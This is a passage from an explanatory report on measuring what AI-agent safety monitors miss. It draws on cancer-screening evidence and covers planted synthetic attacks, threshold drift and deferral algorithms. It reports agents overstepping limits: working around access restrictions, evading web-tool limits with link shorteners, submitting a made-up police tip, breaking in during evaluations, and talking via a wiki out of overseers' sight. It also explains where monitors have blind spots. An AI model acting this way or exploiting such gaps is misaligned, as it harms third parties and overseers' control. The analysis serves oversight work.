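For agents, the equivalent of a rapid rescreen is a second, cheaper model that scans everything the first monitor cleared. It could find many more misses than a small audit, but the number it finds is a poor guide to the total unless the operator knows how well the second model detects misses. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* similarly notes that rapid review of smears can give an early warning about a particular screener, but relies on another subjective reading that no tissue sample has confirmed.

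### Planted cases

At least two Welsh laboratories tested their rapid reviewers by slipping known abnormal slides in among the negatives. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. Over months, the results give the airport a catch rate for each screener and each type of threat.

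US rules on smears include an open version of this test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), technicians who have failed earlier tests must score at least 90% on a set of 20 slides. An open test measures how well people perform when they know someone is checking, which may be better than how they usually perform. The set is also small, so if every slide counts equally, someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of passing.

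A planted case tests only the stages after the point where the operator inserts it. A baggage screener sees every bag, so threat image projection tests only the screener. In an agent cascade, a harmful transcript placed among the flagged cases also tests only the reviewer, while one placed in the raw logs tests the whole cascade, including whether the logs reach the monitor.

Planting takes less work than auditing because the operator controls how many harmful cases there are. If World A's operator plants 50 cases a week in the raw logs, the monitor flags about 40 of them, and reviewers spend a little over three hours reading these. After four weeks, the operator knows the cascade's sensitivity to this kind of case to within about 6 percentage points. Building cases that reviewers and monitors can't recognise as artificial takes more work than reviewing them. Someone must also withdraw the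 planted cases after review, before the company acts on them.

The same test would greatly overstate sensitivity in World B. The designers can't plant harm they haven't foreseen, so the operator would again measure a sensitivity of about 72%, although the cascade catches only 18% of real harmful actions. The result also depends on which foreseen attacks the designers plant, because monitors catch fewer of the difficult ones.

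AI companies call their planted transcripts synthetic attacks. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found in its 2026 study *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders can't tell from the published figures how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a person. The closest figure is from the small test in which the second stage kept four out of five. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about offline monitoring.

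It recommends that companies report:

1. the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that companies fear, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

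An outsider could use the first three figures to estimate the sensitivity of the whole cascade. If a company monitors 95% of its traffic and sends 76% of planted attacks to reviewers, who escalate 90% of those, the cascade catches about 65% of attacks. This assumes that harmful actions are as likely in monitored traffic as in unmonitored traffic, which wasn't true of the agents that deleted Anthropic's computing jobs. None of the five recommendations includes audits of real unflagged traffic, so a company could follow all of them and still not know whether it was in World A or World B.

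### Comparing two detectors

Capture–recapture estimates the misses from real harmful cases instead of planted ones. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark 100, release them, and later catch another 50. If 10 of the 50 have marks, the first catch included about a fifth of the population, so there are roughly 500 fish. With two ways of detecting harmful actions, the estimate is

total harmful actions = (number found by the first × number found by the second) / number found by both.

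Suppose World A's monitor finds 80 harmful actions and employees independently report 20, 16 of which the monitor had flagged. The monitor's estimated sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, so the estimated total number of harmful actions is 80/0.8, or 100. Neither estimate requires reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions.

Cytology laboratories in Canada and Britain have used this idea to avoid the weakness of rescreening. Renshaw and colleagues studied 51,792 smears at McGill University's hospital laboratory. One technician looked quickly at each slide, usually for 45 to 90 seconds, and another then examined it fully without knowing the first result. Pathologists made the final diagnosis whenever either technician found something. Because the quick look also covered smears that the full examination found to be abnormal, the researchers could measure how many abnormal smears the quick look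 missed.

They then divided the full examination's miss rate by the quick look's sensitivity. If the quick look catches half of the abnormal smears and reveals a 6% miss rate in the full examination, the corrected miss rate is 12%. This is a form of capture–recapture, because the corrected sensitivity equals the share of the quick look's abnormal smears that the full examination also found. The corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, well below what most US laboratories report. Individual technicians' sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%.

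The study also tested whether a laboratory could instead just track how often each technician calls a smear abnormal. In the first period, that rate correlated strongly with sensitivity (0.83). The correlation fell to 0.28 in the second period, and there was none in a group of 11 technicians whose overall sensitivity was 95%. An agent monitor's flag rate could likewise reveal a very bad monitor without helping to distinguish a fairly good one from an excellent one.

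Capture–recapture assumes that the detectors are independent, so the second detector is as likely to find an action the monitor missed as one it caught. If both find the same obvious cases, the method underestimates the misses. The study of Claude Code's permission prompts can be used to test this, because Anthropic planted the dangerous commands and knew the total. Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier blocked 937 and the testers stopped 143, including 137 that the classifier also blocked. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978, which implies that the classifier missed 41 commands, but it actually missed 116.

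Estimates based on employee reports could be much further off. By this method, OpenAI's monitor would have an estimated sensitivity of 100%, because it flagged every problem that employees had reported. But GovAI points out that employees may catch only the obvious cases. In World B, employees might never notice any of the 300 unforeseen actions, and the formula would then leave them out. A better second detector would use different evidence from the first, such as network records or a check for missing files.

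### Misses that surface later

Some misses are found only when their consequences appear, just as some cancers diagnosed between screenings turn out to be tumours that screening missed. To find such misses in Poland, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, matched screening records with the national cancer registry and looked for women who had a negative smear up to 42 months before a diagnosis of cervical cancer. Three experienced pathologists then re-read those slides independently, with two other slides mixed in for each one so that they couldn't assume they were looking at a miss.

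The re-reading separates two kinds of failure. Some slides contained abnormal cells that the first reader overlooked, while others contained none, so no reader could have found the cancer. An operator could re-check agent incidents the same way, by mixing the incident's transcript with ordinary ones and giving them to reviewers who don't know which one it is. If they also miss the harm, the log may not have recorded enough to reveal it, in which case a better monitor reading the same log wouldn't help.

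Anthropic's first search missed the break-in for yet another reason. The company had used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The batch containing the break-in was never among the roughly 141,000 transcripts it scanned, so even a perfect reading of those would have missed it. A random audit would have missed it too, because an audit can draw only from the records on its list. An operator can guard against this by building the list from a separate source, such as the computing system's record of every model run, and looking for runs with no transcript.

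Anthropic then ran a second, much wider search of 481 million transcripts, including its security research team's work, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents. This search found the four known incidents again, which was a small test of its sensitivity, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also very similar, since the same outside partner had built all the exercises involved.

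Auditing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage cleared would have been a more direct test. But if Claude had read a million of them and found nothing harmful, then by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 1,400 harmful ones among the rest. An audit like this can show that a kind of incident is rare without ruling out further cases.

In this search, Anthropic reported no other cases as severe as the four. It then looked for less severe ones, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers these much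 less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It used a Philadelphia police form to submit a made-up tip about having seen someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for violations of those instructions might have cleared the submission.

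The police could have raised the alarm much earlier, but their own filter marked the tip as spam, so no homicide investigator saw it. The department learned of the tip only from Anthropic.

Outsiders noticed other incidents. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services, contacted Anthropic. In September, a group called Nightingale Collective described finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, which the agents were using as a message board during a research task. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Such reports can reveal behaviour that a company's own monitors weren't designed to look for, but only if the agent leaves traces that outsiders will see, so they won't reveal an agent that sabotages files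 inside the company.

Late discoveries alone also can't establish a miss rate. Rijo notes that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Even with both numbers, the most recent months would look safer than they were, because incidents like the false tip take weeks or months to surface. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools block every case in the report, but the report includes only cases people had already found.

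## How thresholds drift when they are tuned on reviewed cases

Suppose World A's operator has done enough audits to know that a threshold of 0.85 catches 80% of harmful actions. That figure describes one monitor and one mix of agents and tasks. If either changes, the same threshold may catch a different share, and the reviewed cases may not show the difference. Operators also use reviewed cases to adjust the threshold and retrain the monitor, so gaps in those cases can make the monitor worse.

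### What moves a threshold

The agents or their tasks may change. Suppose a new agent writes longer scripts, the monitor scores these harmless scripts higher, and false flags double to 10,000 a week. An operator who sets the threshold by how many flags the team can read will raise it until the weekly total is back near 5,080. Some harmful actions will then fall below the threshold even though their scores haven't changed. Harm can also become harder to see. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

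A change in prevalence can make a threshold wrong even if it still catches the same share of harm. If actions scoring just under 0.85 have a 0.0004 chance of being harmful, they aren't worth reviewing, because review only becomes worthwhile at 0.00056. If harm becomes twice as common, that chance rises to 0.0008 and they are worth reviewing.

Replacing the monitor changes what a score means. An operator can pick a new threshold that produces the same number of flags as before, but those 5,080 flags might include 60 true positives instead of 80. The same applies to later stages, such as Anthropic's second-stage filters, which change frequently.

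Staff may also raise the threshold on purpose, because false alarms are the only monitor errors they see. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, points out that the operator chooses how much reading time an AI saves, so the saving is not a property of the technology. The table uses the earlier assumptions about World A's lowest-scoring flags to show what happens if the operator keeps raising the threshold to remove them.

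| Flags a week | True flags | Positive predictive value | Monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,080 | 80 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 4,580 | 79 | 1.7% | 79% |
| 4,080 | 76 | 1.9% | 76% |
| 3,080 | 68 | 2.2% | 68% |

At each step, the queue gets shorter and a larger share of flags is true, so everything the operator can measure improves. Sensitivity falls, but the operator cannot measure it.

Finally, the operator may retrain the monitor on labels that depend on which actions it flagged. In World B, reviewers never see the 300 unforeseen harmful actions each week. If the operator treats unflagged actions as harmless, a year of retraining data contains about 15,600 harmful actions labelled as safe, and the monitor learns to give them low scores. Leaving unflagged actions out of the training data avoids those false labels, but the data then doesn't correct the monitor's scores for the harmful actions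 it missed.

### Drift in clinical tools

Hospitals have measured several of these changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. The researchers had set its threshold on older data, mostly from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as it had on the older data, so the main problem was the threshold.

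The researchers chose the new threshold from recall rates because they didn't yet know which women had cancers that would surface later. In the part of the study that used old records, they had waited 39 months for that information. Raising the threshold was probably right, given how far the AI was from the human readers. But they could immediately count only the recalls it avoided, not the cancers it might miss, and a company reducing the number of flags on its AI agents is in the same position.

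Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer machines, a different mix of cases and changes in the human readers all contributed. In their older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after the mammography equipment's software was upgraded, and that each software version needed its own threshold.

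A drop in recalls is harder to notice than a jump. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With the same threshold of 23 out of 100 for every machine, the AI flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens device and 5.0% of those from a Philips device. It caught about 90% of cancers on the Siemens device but only 23 of 35 (66%) on the Philips. If a clinic switched from the Siemens to the Philips, staff would see far fewer false alarms and might think the AI had improved.

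Setting separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for a GE device and 16 for Philips cut the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%. It also raised sensitivity on the Philips device to 77%, which was still well below sensitivity on the other devices. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure performance, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. The researchers suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the AI at any threshold.

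The best-known case outside imaging involves a model from the health-records company Epic that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19. According to EHRIntelligence, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts per day, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model linked to alert fatigue* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many.

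Wong's team suggested that a new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But COVID-19 patients were often very ill, so many of the extra alerts could have been correct. Counting alerts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Pausing the alerts relieved the nurses either way, but it also stopped any correct sepsis alerts.

### How a range of scores goes silent

Even if the agents and the monitor don't change, bad luck can lead an operator to stop reviewing part of the score range. Suppose a band of scores just above the threshold produces 2,000 flags a week, and 1 in 200 of them is harmful. At the earlier costs, reviewing a week's flags from this band costs 10,000 and prevents about 90,000 in harm, so the operator should keep reviewing it.

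The operator reviews 100 of these flags to decide whether to raise the threshold. The chance that none is harmful is 0.995^100, or about 61%. If none is, an operator who relies on the observed rate estimates a harm rate of zero, which is below the cut-off of 0.00056, and raises the threshold past the band. Ten harmful actions a week then go through unreviewed, and the estimate stays at zero because nobody reviews the band again.

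The operator corrects overestimates of harm but keeps underestimates. If one of the 100 flags is harmful, the observed rate is 1%, twice the true rate. The band then stays open, reviewers keep reading its flags, and the estimate moves toward 0.5%. Of ten bands like this one, about six would close by chance.

A more cautious operator closes a band only when confident that its harm rate is below the cut-off. By the rule of three, that takes 3/0.00056, or about 5,400 reviews without a single harmful case. A band with 1 harmful case in 200 has essentially no chance of passing this test. But the reviews take 450 hours, more than a week's work for the whole World A team. A band that should be closed may need even more reviews. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 42% chance that 5,400 reviews include at least one harmful case, and if they include exactly one, the operator needs about 8,500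 reviews in total.

Another option is to close the band but keep auditing a random sample of its cases. If reviewers read 1% of them, or 20 a week, they find a harmful one after about ten weeks on average, by which time about 100 harmful actions have gone through. If they read 5%, they find one after about two weeks, by which time about 20 have gone through.

### The theory of one-sided feedback

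*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how this problem affects retraining. The operator wants the probability that a case is harmful given its features, but a model trained on reviewed cases estimates that probability given both the features and the fact that someone chose to review the case. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for this, because cases below a strict threshold have no chance of review.

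At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, for example, staff learn whether a child was later removed from home only for the calls they investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on investigated calls made poor predictions for calls that staff had confidently and correctly screened out. Researchers found this only by testing the model on the screened-out calls too. In the real data, the model mostly agreed with staff about such calls.

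De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling the gap with the experts' judgement, by treating a kind of call as safe if staff almost always screen it out. This can work when knowledgeable people have looked at the cases. In an agent cascade, only the monitor has checked the unflagged cases, so the same fix would treat the harmful cases that the monitor consistently misses as safe.

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) names a problem faced by learning algorithms that choose their own cases as they go. The name comes from a person sorting apples who can learn whether an apple is good only by tasting it. For a monitor, tasting means sending an action to review. Needless reviews and missed harms both count as mistakes, but the monitor learns whether an action was harmful only if it is reviewed.

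Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main early result. Take a method that learns the true answer after every case and makes at most *a* needless reviews and *b* misses. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long showed how to convert it into one that sees only the reviewed answers and makes, on average, at most

a + 2√(Tb)

mistakes over T cases. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and T is a million, two mistakes become about 2,000.

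A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are T cases and b blind spots, and the operator reviews each apparently harmless case with probability q. This leads to up to qT needless reviews. Each blind spot lasts until a random review reveals it, after about 1/q misses. The total of needless reviews and misses, qT + b/q, is smallest when q is √(b/T), where it equals 2√(Tb). With one blind spot and a million cases, the operator reviews one apparently harmless case in a thousand, which could mean 1,000 needless reviews and 1,000 misses.

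That balance makes no sense if a miss costs 10,000 and a review costs 5. Minimising cost instead gives q of about 4.5%, or 45,000 reviews and 22 misses. World A's team can do about a ninth of those reviews in a week. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the unrecognised harm continues until someone finds it, but it shows why random checks at a manageable rate can leave a blind spot in place for a long time.

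Learning is also harder when harm is rare. Raman and colleagues compare a world in which only one unknown kind of case is worth tasting with a world in which every kind except one is. With full feedback, a learner needs to make at most one mistake in either world. With one-sided feedback, it still makes at most one in the second world, because it tastes everything until it finds the exception, but in the first world the number of mistakes keeps growing with the number of cases.

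An operator with stored logs can choose which cases to examine first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that, with this freedom, the number of mistakes sometimes stays fixed or grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. But if any one of an unlimited number of kinds of case could be the only harmful kind, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases. An operator looking for unforeseen harm is close to that situation.

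Most of these methods take some of their reviews at random from the cases they would otherwise skip, much like an audit sample. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance (2020)* uses one of the original apple-tasting algorithms in this way to train a model that imitates an expert. It counts errors separately for each type of action, because some types are much more common than others, and asks the expert more often when the imbalance is large. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable method that doesn't use randomness, although its guarantee is slightly weaker.

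*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) counts mistakes and extra reviews separately. Its system can answer or abstain, and it receives the true answer only when it abstains. It starts with a list of candidate rules, abstains at random at a fixed rate, and drops any rule that a revealed answer proves wrong. Over T cases, if mistakes grow as T^μ, extra reviews grow as T^(1−μ), and no method can make both exponents smaller. Leaving out constants, a million cases could mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra reviews, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra reviews.

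This guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to the system's past decisions, but its constants are large. With ten candidate rules and a 1% rate of random review, the 95% guarantee allows about 54,000 mistakes in a million cases. World A has only 100 harmful actions, so the result describes how the trade-off scales rather than how many mistakes an operator should expect.

### KL-PBD: a cautious rule with a queue

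Reviews also take time, so a reviewer's verdict may arrive long after the case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, an October 2026 paper, combines one-sided feedback with a queue. A language model answers a stream of questions and gives each answer one of K confidence levels. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to an expert, and it learns whether the model was right only when the expert has finished. The system incurs a known penalty for each wrong answer it accepts, each question it sends to the expert, and each round a question waits.

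The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level. After n expert labels with an observed accuracy ĥ, the estimate is the lowest accuracy q for which

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of rounds and kl measures how poorly an accuracy of q fits what the experts found. If all n labels are clean, this simplifies to q = exp(−(log T + log log T)/n). With T at a million, 100 clean reviews give a lower bound of only 85% accuracy, so up to 15% of cases could still be wrong.

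KL-PBD sends a question to the expert if this pessimistic accuracy is below a threshold

τ = 1 − (cost of one more deferral)/(cost of a wrong answer).

Deferring one more question delays later ones, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. A question that goes to the expert when the queue is empty may get the machine's answer when eight others are waiting.

The paper measures performance by regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy that knows every accuracy from the start. If each level's accuracy either equals a relevant threshold exactly or differs from it by at least γ, for every such threshold, regret grows at most like K log T/γ. In the worst case, it grows like √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

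In their simple form, these bounds are too loose to be of much use when harm is rare. With 20 levels and a million cases, √(KT) equals the loss from about 4,500 errors, whereas accepting every action in World A would miss only 100 harmful ones. The paper also proves sharper versions, but the basic difficulty is that harm rates of 0.0004 and 0.0008 are very close together and require opposite decisions.

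The experiments used small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions. Confidence was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The table gives average regret after 100,000 questions for one of the models. The "greedy" rule uses the observed accuracy instead of the pessimistic one, and KL-PBD+ is a less cautious variant.

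| Questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy rule | Confidence score taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |

The greedy rule failed the same way the score band did. An optimistic early estimate stopped deferrals at some level, so no later answer corrected it. Results therefore depended heavily on chance. In 100 runs with another model on NuminaMath, the greedy rule's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that deferred least did worst. When the number of questions grew tenfold, the greedy rule's regret also grew about tenfold, while KL-PBD's grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4.

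Caution also has drawbacks. KL-PBD+ did better than KL-PBD in every row, and on NuminaMath, where the confidence score was informative, taking the score at face value also did better than KL-PBD.

### Where the assumptions fail for agents

KL-PBD's experiments involved frequent, low-stakes errors. Under those conditions, the system no longer needs to defer at a level once it has established that the level is at least 69% accurate, and 39 clean reviews are enough for that. Stopping review at a harm rate of 0.00056 requires 99.94% accuracy, which takes nearly 30,000 clean reviews per level when T is a million. The rule of three gives 5,400 because it allows a 1 in 20 chance of error, while KL-PBD allows about 1 in 14 million.

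World A's team would need almost six weeks to do those reviews for one level, and its agents would take another six million actions in that time. Planning for a full year of traffic raises the requirement to about 37,000 reviews, which would take seven weeks for one level and nearly three years for twenty.

The early queue would be even worse, because KL-PBD starts by assuming that the machine is always wrong at every score level and therefore at first treats a score of 0.1 and a score of 0.95 alike. World A's team can read only 0.5% of actions. If it spent the first week reading 5,080 typical actions, it would see about half a harmful action on average, compared with 80 if it read the monitor's flags. The queue would also fill, and actions that didn't fit would go through unreviewed. An operator could avoid this by starting from the existing threshold and past reviews, and applying the cautious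 rule only when deciding whether to stop reviewing a band.

The threshold's dependence on the queue also makes an attacker's decoys more harmful, because a longer queue makes the system accept riskier actions.

The algorithm also assumes that experts are always right. The harm that reviewers overlook matters less than it might seem for choosing what to review. Review is worthwhile if psM is greater than c, where ps is the share of cases in which reviewers would catch real harm. The operator can observe that share and compare it with c/M, which is 0.0005 here. But reviewers tend to become stricter about what they call harmful when harm is rare, so they may find less harm in a band the longer they read it, and a monitor retrained on their decisions learns their mistakes.

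Wrongly upheld flags are a bigger problem for a cautious rule. If reviewers uphold flags on one harmless action in a thousand, every band appears to have a harm rate of at least 0.001. That is above the cut-off, so the rule keeps every band under review. As in audits, a second check on each upheld flag would fix most of this problem.

In the model, cases are independent and come from an unchanging source. Real agent actions come in sessions, so 5,400 clean actions from 54 sessions may be closer to 54 pieces of evidence than to 5,400. The source also changes with every new agent. Once KL-PBD has enough clean reviews to stop deferring at a level, it gets no further labels from that level, so it won't detect a later rise in the harm rate there, even from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. Its caution protects against an unlucky start, but detecting later changes requires random checks that never stop.

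Someone may also change the cases deliberately. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023) studies one-sided feedback when people, such as loan or job applicants, adjust what they submit to suit the decision rule. Réveillard and colleagues argue that in their setting an opponent can keep choosing questions close to the boundary between two answers, so that any system either consults an expert almost every time or keeps making errors at a constant rate. Gangrade's team could prove a better result because their system chooses from a finite list of rules and is judged against the best rule on that list, which may itself send many cases to review.

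Finally, the costs are known in KL-PBD, but in practice nobody knows the cost of a missed harmful action to within a factor of ten. If it is 100,000 instead of 10,000, the cut-off falls to 0.000056 and the cautious operator needs 54,000 clean reviews instead of 5,400.

### Catching drift

An operator can use a frozen reference set to tell whether a change in scores came from the monitor or from the traffic. The set contains actions with carefully checked labels, say 400 harmful and 10,000 harmless, and the operator never trains on it. If the old monitor catches 320 of the harmful actions at a threshold of 0.85 and its replacement catches 290 at the same threshold, the operator can choose a new threshold before switching. If scores on the reference set stay the same while scores on live actions move, the agents or their tasks have changed.

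Like planted cases, the set contains only harm that somebody has already recognised, so sensitivity measured on it would still be about 80% in World B.

Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, plot a figure every week and mark the range expected from past variation. If World A's false alarms were independent, its weekly flags would nearly always number between about 4,870 and 5,290. Real limits have to be wider because traffic varies for ordinary reasons. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week and warn that these make drift hard to detect when disease is rare. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* advise hospitals to watch for increases in alerts. The Philips results suggest that a sudden fall should be taken just as seriously.

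Charting the whole distribution of scores helps. If a new agent's harmful actions score 0.8 instead of 0.9, they are no longer flagged but may raise the count of scores between 0.75 and 0.85. This works only when the scores of many actions shift. The 300 unforeseen actions in World B are 0.03% of the traffic, too few to show on any such chart.

Audits can reveal them, but an ordinary chart of the audited miss rate would be zero almost every week. Counting finds over a longer period works better. With 1,000 random audits of unflagged actions a week, the chance of two or more finds in ten weeks is about 2% in World A and 83% in World B. An operator could therefore investigate after the second find.

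The operator should validate the system again whenever a release replaces the monitor or the agents. For a new monitor, the operator can run both versions on the same traffic for a while and compare their true flags. For a new agent, the operator needs new planted cases and extra audits of low scores, because clean reviews of the previous agent are weak evidence about the new one. Kelly and colleagues recommend plans that set out in advance how an AI system may change after deployment. For a monitor, the plan could state how far staff may move the threshold before someone has to measure sensitivity again.

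Staff should also log the reason for every threshold change, the flag counts before and after, and the best estimate of how many true flags the change gives up. An operator might choose the same new threshold because the team is two people short or because 5,400 reviews found no harm, but should reverse a change made for short staffing when the two people are back. Staff can also use the log to track the combined effect of small changes. None of the three changes in the earlier table removed more than eight true flags a week, but together they lowered the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 68%.

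## What breast-screening trials show about whole cascades

The radiology evidence so far mostly covers one part of a cascade, such as how a reader responds to software marks or how a threshold drifts. Since 2021, screening programmes in Sweden, Germany and Spain have tested complete cascades, from the AI's first score to the final diagnosis, on ordinary patients. The Swedish trial also counted cancers diagnosed in the two years after a clear result, so it comes closest to measuring what a whole cascade misses.

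### MASAI: an AI score that sets the number of readers

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this with a system in which an AI program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara's developer had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial.

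Radiologists knew the AI's score before they read the image. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after reading the image without them. If a mammogram scored in roughly the top 1%, they were instructed to recall the woman for more tests unless the AI was obviously wrong. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the scores to influence the readers, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers.

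Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two systems. Lång and colleagues checked safety after the first 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000. It found 6.1 per 1,000, and standard reading found 5.1. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

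| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The AI both removed a reader from most scans and gave the remaining readers extra information, so the trial shows that the combination worked but not how much each change contributed.

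The radiologists also often overruled the AI. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 490 were in the top-scoring category. Radiologists recalled only 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling the other 301 could have raised the number of false alarms by almost half, though only follow-up could show whether some of them had cancer too.

### Whether more cancers got through

MASAI mainly tested whether cutting the reading workload by almost half would lead to more missed cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers set out to show that the new system wasn't worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the lower workload into account.

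The interval-cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper limit is only just inside the non-inferiority margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers as a finding, but the trial didn't establish any reduction.

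The margin is also looser than it sounds, because many interval cancers don't show on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms from 119 Swiss cases and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 cancers that appeared after three-dimensional mammograms and classed 17% as clear misses, 41% as invisible and the rest as having shown faint signs.

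If the Swiss share applied to MASAI's standard group, readers could have caught about 29 of its 93 interval cancers. A 20% increase in interval cancers, which is the margin, would add about 19. If a second reader would have spotted all 19, avoidable misses would rise by about two-thirds, from 29 to 48, without exceeding the margin. The invisible cancers also make improvements hard to detect, because even readers who never overlooked a visible cancer would have reduced the interval-cancer rate by less than a third.

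This kind of evidence takes years to collect. After screening the last woman in December 2022, the researchers waited two years for interval cancers to appear and planned another six months for the regional cancer registry to record them. They published the result in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its maker has since released newer versions. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions on cases with known outcomes, much like the frozen reference set described earlier.

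### Finding more cancers and missing fewer

The AI group had 420 cancers, counting those found at screening and between screenings, while the standard group had 355. Random assignment should give two groups of this size nearly the same number of cancers, and the gap of 65 is more than twice what chance would usually produce.

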